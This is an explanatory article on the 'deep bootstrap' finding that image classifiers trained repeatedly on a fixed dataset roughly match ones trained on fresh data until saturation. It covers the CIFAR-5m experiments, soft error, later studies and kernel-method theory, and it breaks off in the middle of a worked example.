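# The Deep Bootstrap Finding: When Training Longer on Fixed Data Matches Training on Fresh Data

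## Training on reused data and training on fresh data

The deep bootstrap finding is that a neural network trained to classify images from one fixed set makes about as many mistakes on new images as an identical network trained for the same time on a constant supply of fresh ones. The match lasts until the first network has almost fitted its fixed set. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compares a network that made 100 passes over 50,000 images with one that made a single pass over 5 million, and their results on new images stayed close throughout training.

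This is surprising because the second network had a hundred times as many different images to learn from, which one would expect to help a great deal. One would also expect a network to learn little from seeing the same image for the hundredth time, or even to do worse because repetition encourages it to memorise. Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021) remark in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that, as far as anyone knew beforehand, the two ways of training could have been unrelated.

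### The vocabulary of training

A sample is one training example, here an image with its correct label, such as "cat" or "truck". Samples come from a distribution, which determines how likely each labelled image is to appear. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes an image and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function scores those probabilities against the correct label, giving a low loss to a confident right answer and a high loss to a confident wrong one.

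Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss through many small changes to the model's weights. At each step, the training program takes a small group of samples, called a batch, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the average loss on that batch, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The method is called stochastic because each batch is a small sample of a much larger body of data, so it gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction.

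An epoch is one full pass over a fixed dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues used batches of 128 samples, so one epoch over 50,000 images took about 390 steps and 100 epochs took about 39,000. A single pass over 5 million images also takes about 39,000 steps. The networks trained in these two ways therefore received the same number of updates from batches of the same size, and differed only in how many distinct images they were trained on.

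Training error is the share of its own training samples that a network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on samples from the same distribution that played no part in training, and it is the figure that matters to anyone who wants to use the network. (The main experiments use a graded version of it, which takes account of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.)

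The empirical loss is the average loss over the samples in the training set. The population loss is the average over every image that might turn up, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can compute the population loss exactly for real photographs, but a large test set gives a good estimate. The two losses can differ greatly. For example, a network that stored the label of every training image and guessed at random on all others would have an empirical loss near zero but a high population loss.

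### The two runs

In the textbook form of SGD, every step uses new data. *Machine Learning* (2025) divides an update into taking new samples, using them to estimate the gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest), and changing the parameters. When practitioners can't get new samples for every update, they take batches from a stored dataset instead. The deep bootstrap experiments compare these two procedures.

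In a fixed-data run, the experimenter draws *n* samples once, initializes the weights, and takes *t* steps, each on a batch from those *n* samples. Nakkiran and colleagues call this the "Real World" because it is the usual practice. In a fresh-data run, which they call the "Ideal World", every batch is newly drawn from the same distribution. The two runs are otherwise identical, with the same network architecture, batch size and learning-rate schedule.

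The two runs are effectively the same until the second epoch, when samples first repeat. In the example with 50,000 images, the last 99 of the 100 epochs reuse images that the network has already trained on, and a difference between the runs could build up over those epochs.

There is good reason to expect a difference between training on reused data and training on fresh data. In a fresh-data run, each batch is a new sample from the distribution, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient of the population loss. The network's error on a batch, measured just before the update, is therefore both a training error and a test error. A fixed-data run follows the gradient of the empirical loss. After the first epoch, the weights already reflect the images in each batch, so the loss on them is lower than it would be on new images, and the gradient can point towards features that only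 those images have.

Nakkiran and colleagues claim a match only up to saturation, the moment when the fixed-data run's training error falls below 1%. The two runs must eventually diverge, because a fixed-data run slows down once it has nearly fitted its training set and has hardly any loss left to reduce, while a fresh-data run can keep improving.

### Two ways to split the test error

Write Test(*n*, *t*) for the test error of a fixed-data run with *n* samples after *t* steps, and Train(*n*, *t*) for its training error. The classical theory of generalization, which asks why a network that does well on its training samples also does well on others, starts from this equation:

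Test(*n*, *t*) = Train(*n*, *t*) + [Test(*n*, *t*) − Train(*n*, *t*)]

The term in brackets is the generalization gap. The equation is true by arithmetic, and its purpose is to split the problem between two bodies of theory. One explains how training reduces the training error, and the other explains why the gap stays small.

Splitting test error into training error and a generalization gap works well enough when neither term is close to zero. However, many modern networks have so many weights that they can fit their training set almost perfectly. If a network has a training error of zero and a test error of 10%, the gap is also 10%, so explaining the gap means explaining the whole test error. If another design also fits its training set perfectly but has a test error of 30%, the entire difference between the two networks is in the gap, and the split doesn't help explain it. Nakkiran and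 colleagues also object that most known techniques for bounding the gap give vacuous results for modern networks, such as a guarantee that the error will be under 100%, and do not predict which networks will do better.

Their alternative replaces the training error with the test error of a fresh-data run, Test(∞, *t*):

Test(*n*, *t*) = Test(∞, *t*) + [Test(*n*, *t*) − Test(∞, *t*)]

The term in brackets is the bootstrap error, the extra test error from reusing samples. If the network with the 10% test error would have reached 9% on fresh data, the equation becomes 10 = 9 + 1. Nine points of the error would then remain after *t* steps of training even with unlimited data, and only one point comes from having a finite dataset.

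The slides that Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2021) prepared on the framework include a thought experiment in which every image gets one of ten labels at random. A large network can memorise its training labels, so its training error is zero, but its predictions on new images are no better than chance and are wrong 90% of the time. The generalization gap is 90 percentage points. A network trained on fresh data does no better on new images, because there is no pattern to learn, so the bootstrap error is about zero. A small bootstrap error therefore doesn't show that a network performs well, only that the fresh-data run is the right place to look for the reasons behind its performance.

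The second equation, like the first, is true by arithmetic, and a similar identity would hold with any quantity in place of Test(∞, *t*). It is useful only if the bootstrap error is small in cases people care about, which has to be tested by experiment. Where it is small, the final test error of a fixed-data run is roughly the error that a fresh-data run has reached at the step where the fixed-data run saturates. The final error then depends on how fast the test error falls on fresh data and how fast the network fits its fixed training set. Sedghi and Nakkiran conclude that a good training method reduces test error quickly on fresh data without fitting the fixed training set too quickly. On their account, data augmentation (such as random cropping and flipping of the training images) helps mainly by delaying saturation, so that the fixed-data run has longer to follow the fresh-data one.

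The framework replaces a question about generalization with one about optimization, which helps only to the extent that the new question is easier to study. Researchers still do not know why one network design lowers the population loss faster than another, as noted in the 2021 slides.

### Why it is called a bootstrap

The name comes from the statistical bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979 as a way to judge how much an estimate would vary if the data were collected again. Suppose a researcher has measured the heights of 100 people and found the median. Measuring more groups of 100 people would show how much the median varies, but the researcher has only one sample. So the researcher draws 100 heights at random from that sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, and takes the median of the result. After many repetitions, the spread of these medians approximates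 the spread that new samples from the population would have shown.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe network training in the same form. They treat the whole procedure as a function *G*, whose input is a long sequence of samples and whose output is the test error of a network trained on those samples in order. The fresh-data result is *G* applied to new draws from the distribution, and the fixed-data result is *G* applied to an equally long sequence taken from the *n* samples in hand. The difference between the two values is the bootstrap error. Statisticians study the same kind of difference to assess how well Efron's method works.

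The analogy to Efron's bootstrap is inexact. Efron's method draws with replacement, so 50,000 draws from 50,000 images would miss about 37% of the images and pick many others more than once. The experiments instead use every image exactly once per epoch, a difference that Nakkiran and colleagues point out. A bootstrap resample is also normally the same size as the original dataset, while the training sequence in the example with 50,000 images is 100 times as long. Existing bootstrap theory does not cover neural networks, so its guarantees do not carry over.

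### From training time to sample size

Bayesian statistics gives a second reason to care whether reused samples can stand in for fresh ones. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights rather than choosing one. As it sees data, it shifts probability toward the settings that make the observed samples more likely. The revised distribution is called the posterior. In this sense, "learning" means the change in the posterior as the number of samples grows, and it involves no training steps.

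In simple statistical models, the posterior narrows smoothly around a single best answer as the amount of data grows. Neural networks behave differently, because many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, is a theory of Bayesian learning for such models. It predicts that at certain sample sizes, most of the posterior's probability can shift abruptly from one region of weight settings to another, typically from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex, more accurate ones.

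Networks trained by SGD also often seem to develop in stages, with relatively stable stretches between periods of faster change. The developmental hypothesis is that these are the same stages that Bayesian learning goes through as sample size grows, and that they appear in the same order as training time increases. Researchers already use this idea as a working method. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) models a training run as an idealized Bayesian learning process, derives predictions about its stages from singular learning theory, and tests them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

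The move from "more samples" to "more training" has less justification than its use might suggest. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, called it "not a theoretically justified step at this point" in an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He described it as a prediction one might make and then check. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a 2026 paper, still calls the relation to SGD conjectural.

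The deep bootstrap finding seems relevant to a difficulty in this step, which is matching the stages of SGD training to those of a Bayesian posterior. A posterior depends on which samples the learner has, so going over the same 50,000 images again doesn't change it, while SGD on those images keeps changing the network for 39,000 steps. This mismatch disappears in a fresh-data run, because training time and sample size rise together. With batches of 128, a network has used 128 new samples after one step and 128,000 after a thousand. If a fixed-data run does track a fresh-data run until saturation, its thousandth step might also count as 128,000 samples, even though the dataset holds only 50,000. The stages of an ordinary training run could then correspond to those of a posterior at sample sizes well beyond the size of the dataset.

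This argument relies on more than Nakkiran and colleagues measured. They compared performance on test images, and two networks can make the same number of mistakes while working quite differently inside. The 2021 slides list whether the internal representations also match as an open problem.

Even a perfect match between training on reused data and training on fresh data would only relate one form of SGD to another. A fresh-data run changes a single setting of the weights in small steps, whereas a posterior is a distribution over all settings. There is one known link between them. *Machine Learning* notes that, under suitable conditions, the noise in SGD keeps the weights moving so that in the long run they follow the posterior distribution. But that result describes where a very long run ends up, and the developmental hypothesis is about the order of events along the way. *Dynamical versus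 Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the abrupt changes in training have counterparts in the posterior, but states that the two are not necessarily related. The posterior can shift between regions of weight settings that are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, and SGD may never move from one to the other.

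## The paired experiments on image classifiers

Comparing training on reused data with training on fresh data requires far more images than most research datasets contain. CIFAR-10, a standard test of image classification, has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. To match a run that goes through them 100 times, a fresh-data run needs 5 million different images from the same distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't have that many photographs, so they generated the images instead.

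### CIFAR-5m

The team generated 6 million images with a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Other researchers had already trained this model on the CIFAR-10 training images. The model doesn't supply labels, so the team labeled each image with a second network, which classifies CIFAR-10 images with 98.5% accuracy. They named the result CIFAR-5m, trained on 5 million of the images, and kept the rest for testing. Other researchers still use the dataset when they need many images. *Spectral Reach* (2026), for example, trains small transformers on it in a single pass to predict the next pixel of an image.

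To check how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, Nakkiran and colleagues trained the same architectures separately on 50,000 real and 50,000 synthetic images, then tested each trained network on both kinds. They used ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, both convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image.

| Network | Trained on | Test error on CIFAR-10 | Test error on CIFAR-5m |
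|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-5m | 8.8% | 9.7% |

A network trained only on synthetic images classifies about nine in ten real images correctly, so the two distributions are close but not interchangeable. The networks trained on synthetic images made more than twice as many mistakes on real images as the networks trained on real images. The networks trained on real images did slightly better even on the synthetic test images.

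Both runs in a pair draw on the same synthetic images, so the comparison is fair even if the images don't look like photographs. A more serious worry is that the 5 million images may lack variety, because the diffusion model learned from only 50,000 photographs. If they vary less than real photographs do, fresh images help less than usual and the two runs are more likely to match. The experiments on CIFAR-5m can't rule this out, so the tests on real photographs are important even though they are less exact.

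### How each pair of runs worked

The first comparison used three very different networks: ResNet-18, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a Vision Transformer. An MLP connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next, and this one had five hidden layers of 2,048 units each. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into small patches and learns how to combine information from them.

The learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) shrank towards zero during each run. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times, with a new training set, new starting weights and a new order of samples each time, and plotted the median.

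Both runs also used the standard augmentation for CIFAR-10, which shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and flips half of the images left to right. The 81 possible shifts and two orientations give each image 162 versions, and a network trained on an image 100 times will get about 75 of them. This makes the two runs slightly less different, because the fixed-data run reuses the same 50,000 photographs but not always the same versions of them.

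The researchers scored the networks by soft error, which is one minus the probability a network gives to the correct label. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a picture of a cat, the soft error is 0.3. The ordinary error, or hard error, is zero because "cat" is the most probable label. Averaged over many images, soft error is the share of images the network would be expected to get wrong if it picked each label at random according to its own probabilities.

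Both runs stopped when the fixed-data run reached saturation, or after the planned number of epochs if it never did. Without this limit, the claim would be false for almost any network, because only the fresh-data run can keep improving.

Stopping at 1% training error leaves out little of practical interest, because the test error of the fixed-data runs was essentially flat after that point. However, a fixed-data run slows down gradually as fewer images remain to be fit, so a threshold of 5% would probably give smaller gaps and a threshold of 0.1% larger ones.

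### How close the runs were

All three networks had a small bootstrap error throughout training, even though the gap between their training and test error grew large. The ResNet ended with a lower test error than the MLP when both trained on 50,000 images, and had the same advantage when both trained on fresh images.

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran a broader test on CIFAR-5m, using standard designs that ranged from fully connected networks and AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to more modern networks such as DenseNet. They trained each at initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The final soft errors of the paired runs were again very close, including for combinations of network and learning rate that performed badly.

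Famous networks may be a biased sample, since researchers have spent years selecting designs that do well on small image datasets. The team therefore drew 500 convolutional networks at random from DARTS, a large family of designs that other researchers had defined for automated search. These networks had between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights. The paired runs often ended within 3% of each other, which is a small gap compared with the effect one might expect from 100 times as many images. However, some pairs may have differed by more, and even three percentage points would matter a good deal for a network whose error is only 10%.

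The match extended to sudden changes during training. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped to a tenth of its current value after one third of training and again after two thirds. In ordinary training, the test error usually falls sharply at each drop. The fresh-data run showed corresponding falls at the same steps, so these sudden improvements aren't peculiar to fitting a fixed dataset. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing stages of learning, although the experimenters caused the change themselves by altering the learning rate.

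The team also replaced SGD with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the learning rate separately for each weight, and in other experiments replaced the usual loss with squared error. The squared-error networks don't produce probabilities, so the team could measure only hard error. The gap was reasonably small, with some deviations among the networks that had the lowest errors.

### Dogs and birds

To test real photographs, Nakkiran and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with a thousand classes. ImageNet has too few images for a fresh-data run on the full task, so they made an easier task called ImageNet-DogBird. They merged 63 classes of hunting dog into one class and 59 classes of bird into another, which gave about 155,000 photographs to classify as either hunting dog or bird.

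The fixed-data run went through 10,000 photographs 120 times, for a total of 1.2 million draws. Only 155,000 photographs were available for the "fresh-data" run, so it had to go through them nearly eight times, using a different random crop, size and orientation each time. The paired runs ended with similar test errors for many kinds of network and for ResNet-18s of different widths.

This experiment compares using each photograph 120 times with using each one about eight times. If most of the harm from repetition came from the first few repeats, it would affect both runs and the comparison would not show it. The task is also easy enough that a ResNet-18 reaches 95% accuracy after training on 10,000 photographs, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. The result makes it less likely that the match is an artefact of synthetic images, but the evidence from comparisons with truly fresh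 data comes mainly from CIFAR-5m.

### What a larger fixed dataset changes

To test the effect of sample size, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on fixed datasets of *n* images from CIFAR-5m, for several values of *n*, and stopped each run at 1% training error. The fresh-data run doesn't depend on *n*, so a single fresh-data curve is the reference for every size.

Increasing the dataset size *n* mainly delayed saturation. With few images, the network fitted them early, left the fresh-data curve while the error on that curve was still high, and then barely improved. With more images, it followed the curve for longer and reached a lower final error. To a lesser extent, increasing *n* also narrowed the gap between the paired runs, which could differ noticeably at small *n* but were close at the sizes people normally use. The team found the same pattern with the other standard network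 designs.

In these experiments, more data helps mostly by giving the network more to fit, which lets it train usefully for more steps. A larger sample also represents the distribution better, so what the network learns from it carries over better to new images. This second effect is the usual explanation for why more data helps, but it accounts for less of the benefit here.

The two effects can be put into a formula when the gap is small. Write *T*(*n*) for the number of steps a fixed-data run takes to saturate. Nakkiran and colleagues found in their experiments that the error on fresh data falls roughly as a power of the number of steps:

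Test(∞, *t*) ≈ *A t*^(−*α*)

Suppose that the saturation time also follows a power law, *T*(*n*) ≈ *C n*^*β*. The final error on *n* samples is then about the error on the fresh-data curve at step *T*(*n*):

Test(*n*, *T*(*n*)) ≈ *A* (*C n*^*β*)^(−*α*) = *A C*^(−*α*) *n*^(−*αβ*)

The exponents multiply. In the simplest case *β* is 1, so a network needs about the same number of epochs to fit a dataset of any size. Error then falls with the number of samples at the same rate as it falls with steps on fresh data. If *α* were 0.5, for example, a dataset four times as large would take four times as many steps to fit and end with half the error.

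This is the most suggestive of the 2020 results for the comparison with Bayesian learning. It shows one way sample size and training time can be interchangeable in ordinary training. All the runs follow the same curve of test error, and a run on more data ends further along it. The curve doesn't show what happens inside the networks.

### Why some designs do better

Nakkiran and colleagues also used paired runs to find out whether several familiar improvements speed up learning on fresh data or delay saturation.

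One experiment compared two networks, D-CONV and D-FC. D-CONV is a convolutional network with about 6.6 million weights. D-FC has the same layout, but each unit has its own weights connecting it to everything in the layer below, for a total of about 1.17 billion. D-FC can represent every function that D-CONV can, because it could in principle learn the same pattern detector at every position. Both networks fit 50,000 images almost perfectly, but D-CONV does much better on new ones.

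Researchers usually attribute such a difference to implicit bias. Many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly, and SGD is thought to tend towards a good one in the convolutional network and a worse one in the fully connected network. A fresh-data run has no fixed training set, so it has no such set of perfect fits for SGD to select from. D-CONV still learned faster than D-FC from fresh images, and the test errors were nearly identical to those of the fixed-data runs.

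This shows that an explanation limited to how networks fit a fixed dataset would leave most of the difference unexplained. Implicit bias may still be present, since whatever leads SGD to a good solution on a fixed dataset may also make it learn quickly on fresh data.

The experiments on data augmentation show the delay in saturation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, random crops and flips left the fresh-data curve almost unchanged but made the network take much longer to fit the fixed dataset. On fresh data, augmentation also made little difference to VGG, but significantly slowed AlexNet and an MLP. The researchers suggest that ResNet and VGG are less affected because they average over all positions near the output, so shifting an image changes little. Sedghi and Nakkiran add that stronger methods, such as blending two images or cutting out part of one, can also do harm on fresh data, but that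 the extra training time before the network fits the fixed dataset outweighs this harm.

The researchers compared Vision Transformers that started from random weights with ones that had first been trained on ImageNet. These pretrained networks learned faster from fresh images and ended with correspondingly lower error when trained on the fixed dataset. The same was true of an MLP, even though its pretraining had reached only 21% accuracy on ImageNet.

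Another pretraining experiment used only real images. Nakkiran and colleagues took an early version and the final version of Image-GPT, a transformer trained to generate images, and trained each to classify CIFAR-10 images using a fixed set of only 2,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 25 times as many, so they could also train each version on fresh images without synthetic data. The final version learned faster on fresh images and did better on the fixed set. This partly addresses the worry about CIFAR-5m, but only for a heavily pretrained network and a short run.

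These results also suggest why engineers can use the same designs on datasets too large for a network to fit and on datasets it can fit completely. ResNet-101, for instance, does well both on a billion Instagram images and on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. On the larger set, all that matters is how fast a network learns. If the bootstrap error is small, learning fast on fresh data is also an advantage on the smaller set, where one would expect resistance to overfitting to matter more.

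### Why the choice of measure matters

The result depends partly on soft error, which is an unusual measure. The reason is clearest when labels are noisy. Suppose each image in some group has label 1 with probability 0.8 and label 0 with probability 0.2, and nothing in the image reveals which.

The best possible classifier always answers 1 and is wrong 20% of the time. A network trained on fresh data for long enough approaches this classifier. It gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, so 1 is its top answer.

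By contrast, a network that has memorised a fixed training set has fitted some images in the group with the label 1 and others with the label 0, all with high confidence. Its prediction for a new image depends on which of the memorised images the new one most resembles, so it predicts 1 about 80% of the time and 0 about 20% of the time. The probability that it predicts 1 and the label is 0 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse is also 0.16, so its hard error is 0.32.

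The soft errors are equal. The memorising network assigns almost all the probability to one label each time, so its soft error is the same as its hard error, 0.32. The network trained on fresh data assigns a probability of 0.2 to the wrong label in the 80% of cases where the label is 1, and 0.8 in the other 20%. Its soft error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

| | Hard error | Soft error |
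|---|---|---|
| Best classifier, giving the label 1 a probability of 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Network that has memorised noisy labels | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Real networks seem to memorise in this way. The slides by Nakkiran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal, in which 30% of the cats in the CIFAR-10 training set were labelled "dog". A ResNet that fitted these labels perfectly classified about 30% of the cats in the test set as dogs, and its answers for the other classes were unaffected.

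If the runs were compared by hard error, the gap of 0.12 in this example would remain however large the network and the dataset became. The researchers used soft error because it allows the gap to go to zero in that limit. They also give the less principled reason that the gap was often smaller with soft error. They report hard errors as well, and the gap in those was often reasonably small too, though less consistently.

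The argument for soft error is sound, but two networks with equal soft error can still differ in ways that matter to users. Someone who needs one answer per image would much prefer the network that is wrong 20% of the time to the one that is wrong 32% of the time. CIFAR-5m is also a weak test of this problem because a network assigned its labels. The same image would presumably always get the same label, which leaves little of the randomness that makes the two hard errors differ. Hard error could differ more on a dataset whose human labellers were careless or disagreed.

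For both the ResNet-18 and the MLP, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test loss of the two runs diverged drastically while the soft error stayed close. The networks in these experiments mostly trained on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label.

They attribute this to the networks' confidence. Once a network has fitted a fixed training set, it can keep lowering its training loss by increasing its weights, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. It becomes just as confident on new images, including the ones it gets wrong. A network trained on fresh data keeps getting some images wrong during training, so its probabilities stay more moderate.

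Two networks can have the same soft error but very different losses. For example, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every image has a soft error of 0.10 and a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 90% of images and only 0.0001 on the rest also has a soft error of 0.10, but its loss is 0.1 × 9.2, or about 0.92, which is nearly nine times as high.

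The two runs diverge in cross-entropy loss, which limits how far the finding can support the developmental hypothesis. Of the measures compared, cross-entropy loss is the closest to the Bayesian one, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner uses to weigh parameter settings.

### Where the match fails, and what later groups found

In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues claimed informally that the bootstrap error is small "in realistic settings" for image classification. They did not specify how small, or how to tell which settings count as realistic. They found larger gaps with small datasets and without augmentation. They also built a linear-regression problem in which the gap is large, and warned that it can be large when test error rises and then falls again during training. Their experiments covered one kind of task and compared the networks only on test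 performance.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of comparison under other conditions in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m without augmentation, using 50,000 images for the fixed-data runs. They also trained a more recent convolutional network on ImageNet and a small language model on web text. For ImageNet, the fixed set had 128,000 photographs and the fresh-data run was again an approximation. In all three settings, the fixed-data runs closely followed the fresh-data runs for most of training and then levelled off. The CIFAR-5m result is the most useful because it shows that the match doesn't depend on augmentation to disguise the repeated images, even if augmentation makes the match closer.

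Vyas and colleagues mainly studied batch size, where reused and fresh data gave different results. On fresh data, larger batches always led to lower test loss after a given number of steps. On reused data, larger batches had lower test loss at first, but it levelled off sooner, and smaller batches eventually reached a lower loss. They conclude that the extra noise of small batches helps a network find better solutions only when it trains on a fixed dataset.

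This reversal is compatible with the 2020 account, although it seems to contradict the idea that whatever learns fastest on fresh data also does best on a fixed dataset. In that account, the final error depends on saturation time as well as on speed, and a larger batch uses up a fixed dataset in fewer steps. At a batch size of 512, a network goes through 50,000 images in about 98 steps, while at a batch size of 32 it takes over 1,500. After the same number of steps, the large-batch run has repeated each image 16 times as often and is likely to saturate much earlier. Vyas and colleagues' results on CIFAR-5m fit this explanation, since the disadvantage of large batches looked similar on reused and fresh data when they counted images processed instead of steps. Earlier saturation may not be the whole explanation.

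Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that different networks gave on the same test images. They trained one network on fresh data at a batch size of 32 and then switched it to 512. Soon after the switch, its predictions were as close to those of a network trained at 512 throughout as two such networks' predictions are to each other. This shows that two runs can train differently and still learn nearly the same function. However, both runs used fresh data. Testing whether the match found in 2020 extends beyond test error would require the same comparison between a fixed-data run and its fresh-data partner.

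Evidence from outside image classification is mixed. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares training networks to predict the forces on atoms with many passes over 1% of a dataset and with a single pass over much more data. With augmentation, the loss on the small dataset fell with added computing power at the same rate as in one-pass training. Without augmentation, it followed such a trend only in the early epochs. Augmentation made more difference here than it seems to have made on CIFAR-5m. A video-generating model in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) came even closer to matching the results of training on more data. Using 55 hours of footage instead of 5,500 for the same amount of training raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980.

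The clearest disagreement comes from *Similarity and Generalization* (2022), in which Fonseca and Guidetti trained networks to judge whether two handwritten digits are the same. Their fixed-data runs went through 12,000 pairs of images 40 times, and their fresh-data runs went through 480,000 pairs once. The fixed-data run diverged from the fresh-data run earlier for an MLP than for a convolutional network, but the two networks also used different loss functions, so the network design may not be the only cause. When some of the pairs had wrong labels, the fixed-data and fresh-data runs didn't match in any setup they tried. The wrong labels raised test error in both kinds of run, but much more in the fixed-data runs.

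At least part of this result is expected, given the noisy-label example. Fonseca and Guidetti plotted test error, and a network that memorises wrong labels makes more hard errors than one that sees each label only once. Their fixed-data runs also continued for all 40 epochs, so some of the gap may have opened after saturation, when the 2020 claim no longer applies. Their result is still a reason for caution in applying that claim more widely, because most real datasets contain label errors, whereas the labels in the main 2020 experiments came from a network that was 98.5% accurate on real images.

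## Mathematical models of reused and fresh data

The image experiments show that the bootstrap error is often small, but they don't show why, or how much data a network needs before the error becomes small. Theorists have studied both questions in models simple enough to solve on paper. Nearly all of these models do regression, predicting a number instead of a label. Their error is the average squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers.

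### Two examples in linear regression

Nakkiran and colleagues included two mathematical models of reused and fresh data in their 2020 paper. Each input is a list of 1,000 random numbers, called coordinates. Ten coordinates have variance 1 and the other 990 have variance 0.1. The correct answer depends on only one of the ten high-variance coordinates. The predictor multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit *n* samples.

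In one example, the correct answer is the value of that coordinate. The fixed-data run has 20 samples, and the fresh-data run reaches a much lower test error. In the other example, the correct answer is only the coordinate's sign, +1 or −1, and the fixed-data run has 100 samples. The two runs' test errors stay close even as the fixed-data run's training error falls far below them.

A linear model can learn the first target perfectly by giving the relevant coordinate a weight of 1 and every other coordinate a weight of 0. With fresh data, its error falls from 1 towards 0. But with 20 fixed samples and 1,000 weights, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, it can only reach linear combinations of the 20 training inputs, and 20 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space capture little of the relevant coordinate.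 The fixed-data run therefore fits its samples largely through irrelevant coordinates and then stops improving.

No linear model can reproduce the sign target. The best one gives the relevant coordinate a weight of √(2/π), or about 0.8, which leaves an error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, even with unlimited data. This limits how much better the fresh-data run can do than the fixed-data run. 100 samples also give a better estimate of the one useful weight than 20 do. The fixed-data run can still lower its training error by using the 990 low-variance coordinates to fit what the relevant coordinate can't. These corrections are spread over many small coordinates and mostly cancel out on a new input, so they add little to the test error.

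The examples differ in both target and sample size, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two. Nakkiran and colleagues call the examples contrived, but they saw behaviour similar to the sign example's in regression on two real image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

### A theorem for kernel methods

In the sign example, neither run can learn one part of the target, and the fixed-data run memorises that part with little effect on its test error. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) proved that the same thing happens in a much broader class of models.

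A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to other inputs, measured by a formula (the kernel) that doesn't change during training. Theorists often use kernel methods in place of neural networks because a very wide network with suitable scaling trains almost like a kernel method.

In the theorem, the inputs are random points on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and each label is the value of an unknown target function plus random noise. The kernel *H* depends only on the angle between two inputs. The prediction *f* of the fixed-data model at any point *x* changes over time according to

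d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = (1/*n*) Σ *H*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))

where the sum runs over the *n* training samples. Each sample pulls the prediction towards correcting the error on that sample, and pulls harder if its input is similar to *x*. The equation for the fresh-data model replaces the average over *n* samples with an average over the whole distribution.

Any target function splits into parts of different degree. The linear part has about *d* terms, one for each coordinate. The quadratic part contains squares and products of two coordinates, so it has on the order of *d*² terms. The cubic part has on the order of *d*³, and so on.

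Learning the part of degree *k* takes about *d*^*k* samples and a time of about *d*^*k*. It needs that many samples because there are about *d*^*k* terms to estimate. It takes that long because the kernel's total strength at each degree is limited and is divided among the terms of that degree. Each term of degree *k* therefore gets a strength of only about *d*^(−*k*), and the time needed to learn a term is inversely proportional to its strength.

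Suppose the training time *t* is between *d*^*j* and *d*^(*j*+1), and the number of samples *n* is between *d*^*s* and *d*^(*s*+1), with neither too close to the ends of its range. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, as *d* grows, the fresh-data model learns the parts of the target up to degree *j*, and the fixed-data model learns the parts up to degree min(*j*, *s*). Each model's test error is the variance of the parts it has not learned plus the variance of the noise.

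The training error matches the fresh-data model's test error while *t* is much smaller than *n*, and goes to zero once *t* is much larger than *n*. It drops because, in high dimensions, an input is much more similar to itself than to any other input, at least in the high-degree terms of the kernel. Each sample therefore pulls the prediction at its own location towards its label, at a rate of about 1/*n* because of the average in the equation. After a time of about *n*, the model has fitted every label, including the noise. It fits them with narrow spikes around the training inputs, and a new input almost never falls close enough to a spike to be affected.

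These rules divide training into three periods. Until *t* approaches *n*, both models have learned the same parts of the target, and the training error equals both test errors. While *t* is between *n* and *d*^(*s*+1), the training error falls to zero but the test errors stay equal, because neither model has had time to learn the part of degree *s* + 1. After *d*^(*s*+1), the fresh-data model learns that part, but the fixed-data model stops improving because it has too few samples to learn it.

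For example, let *d* be 100 and *n* be 100,000. Since *n* is between 100² (10,000) and 100³ (1 million), *s* is 2 and the fixed-data model can learn the linear and quadratic parts. Suppose the target's variance is 1, with 0.5 in the linear part, 0.3 in the quadratic part and 0.2 in the cubic part, and the labels have no noise.

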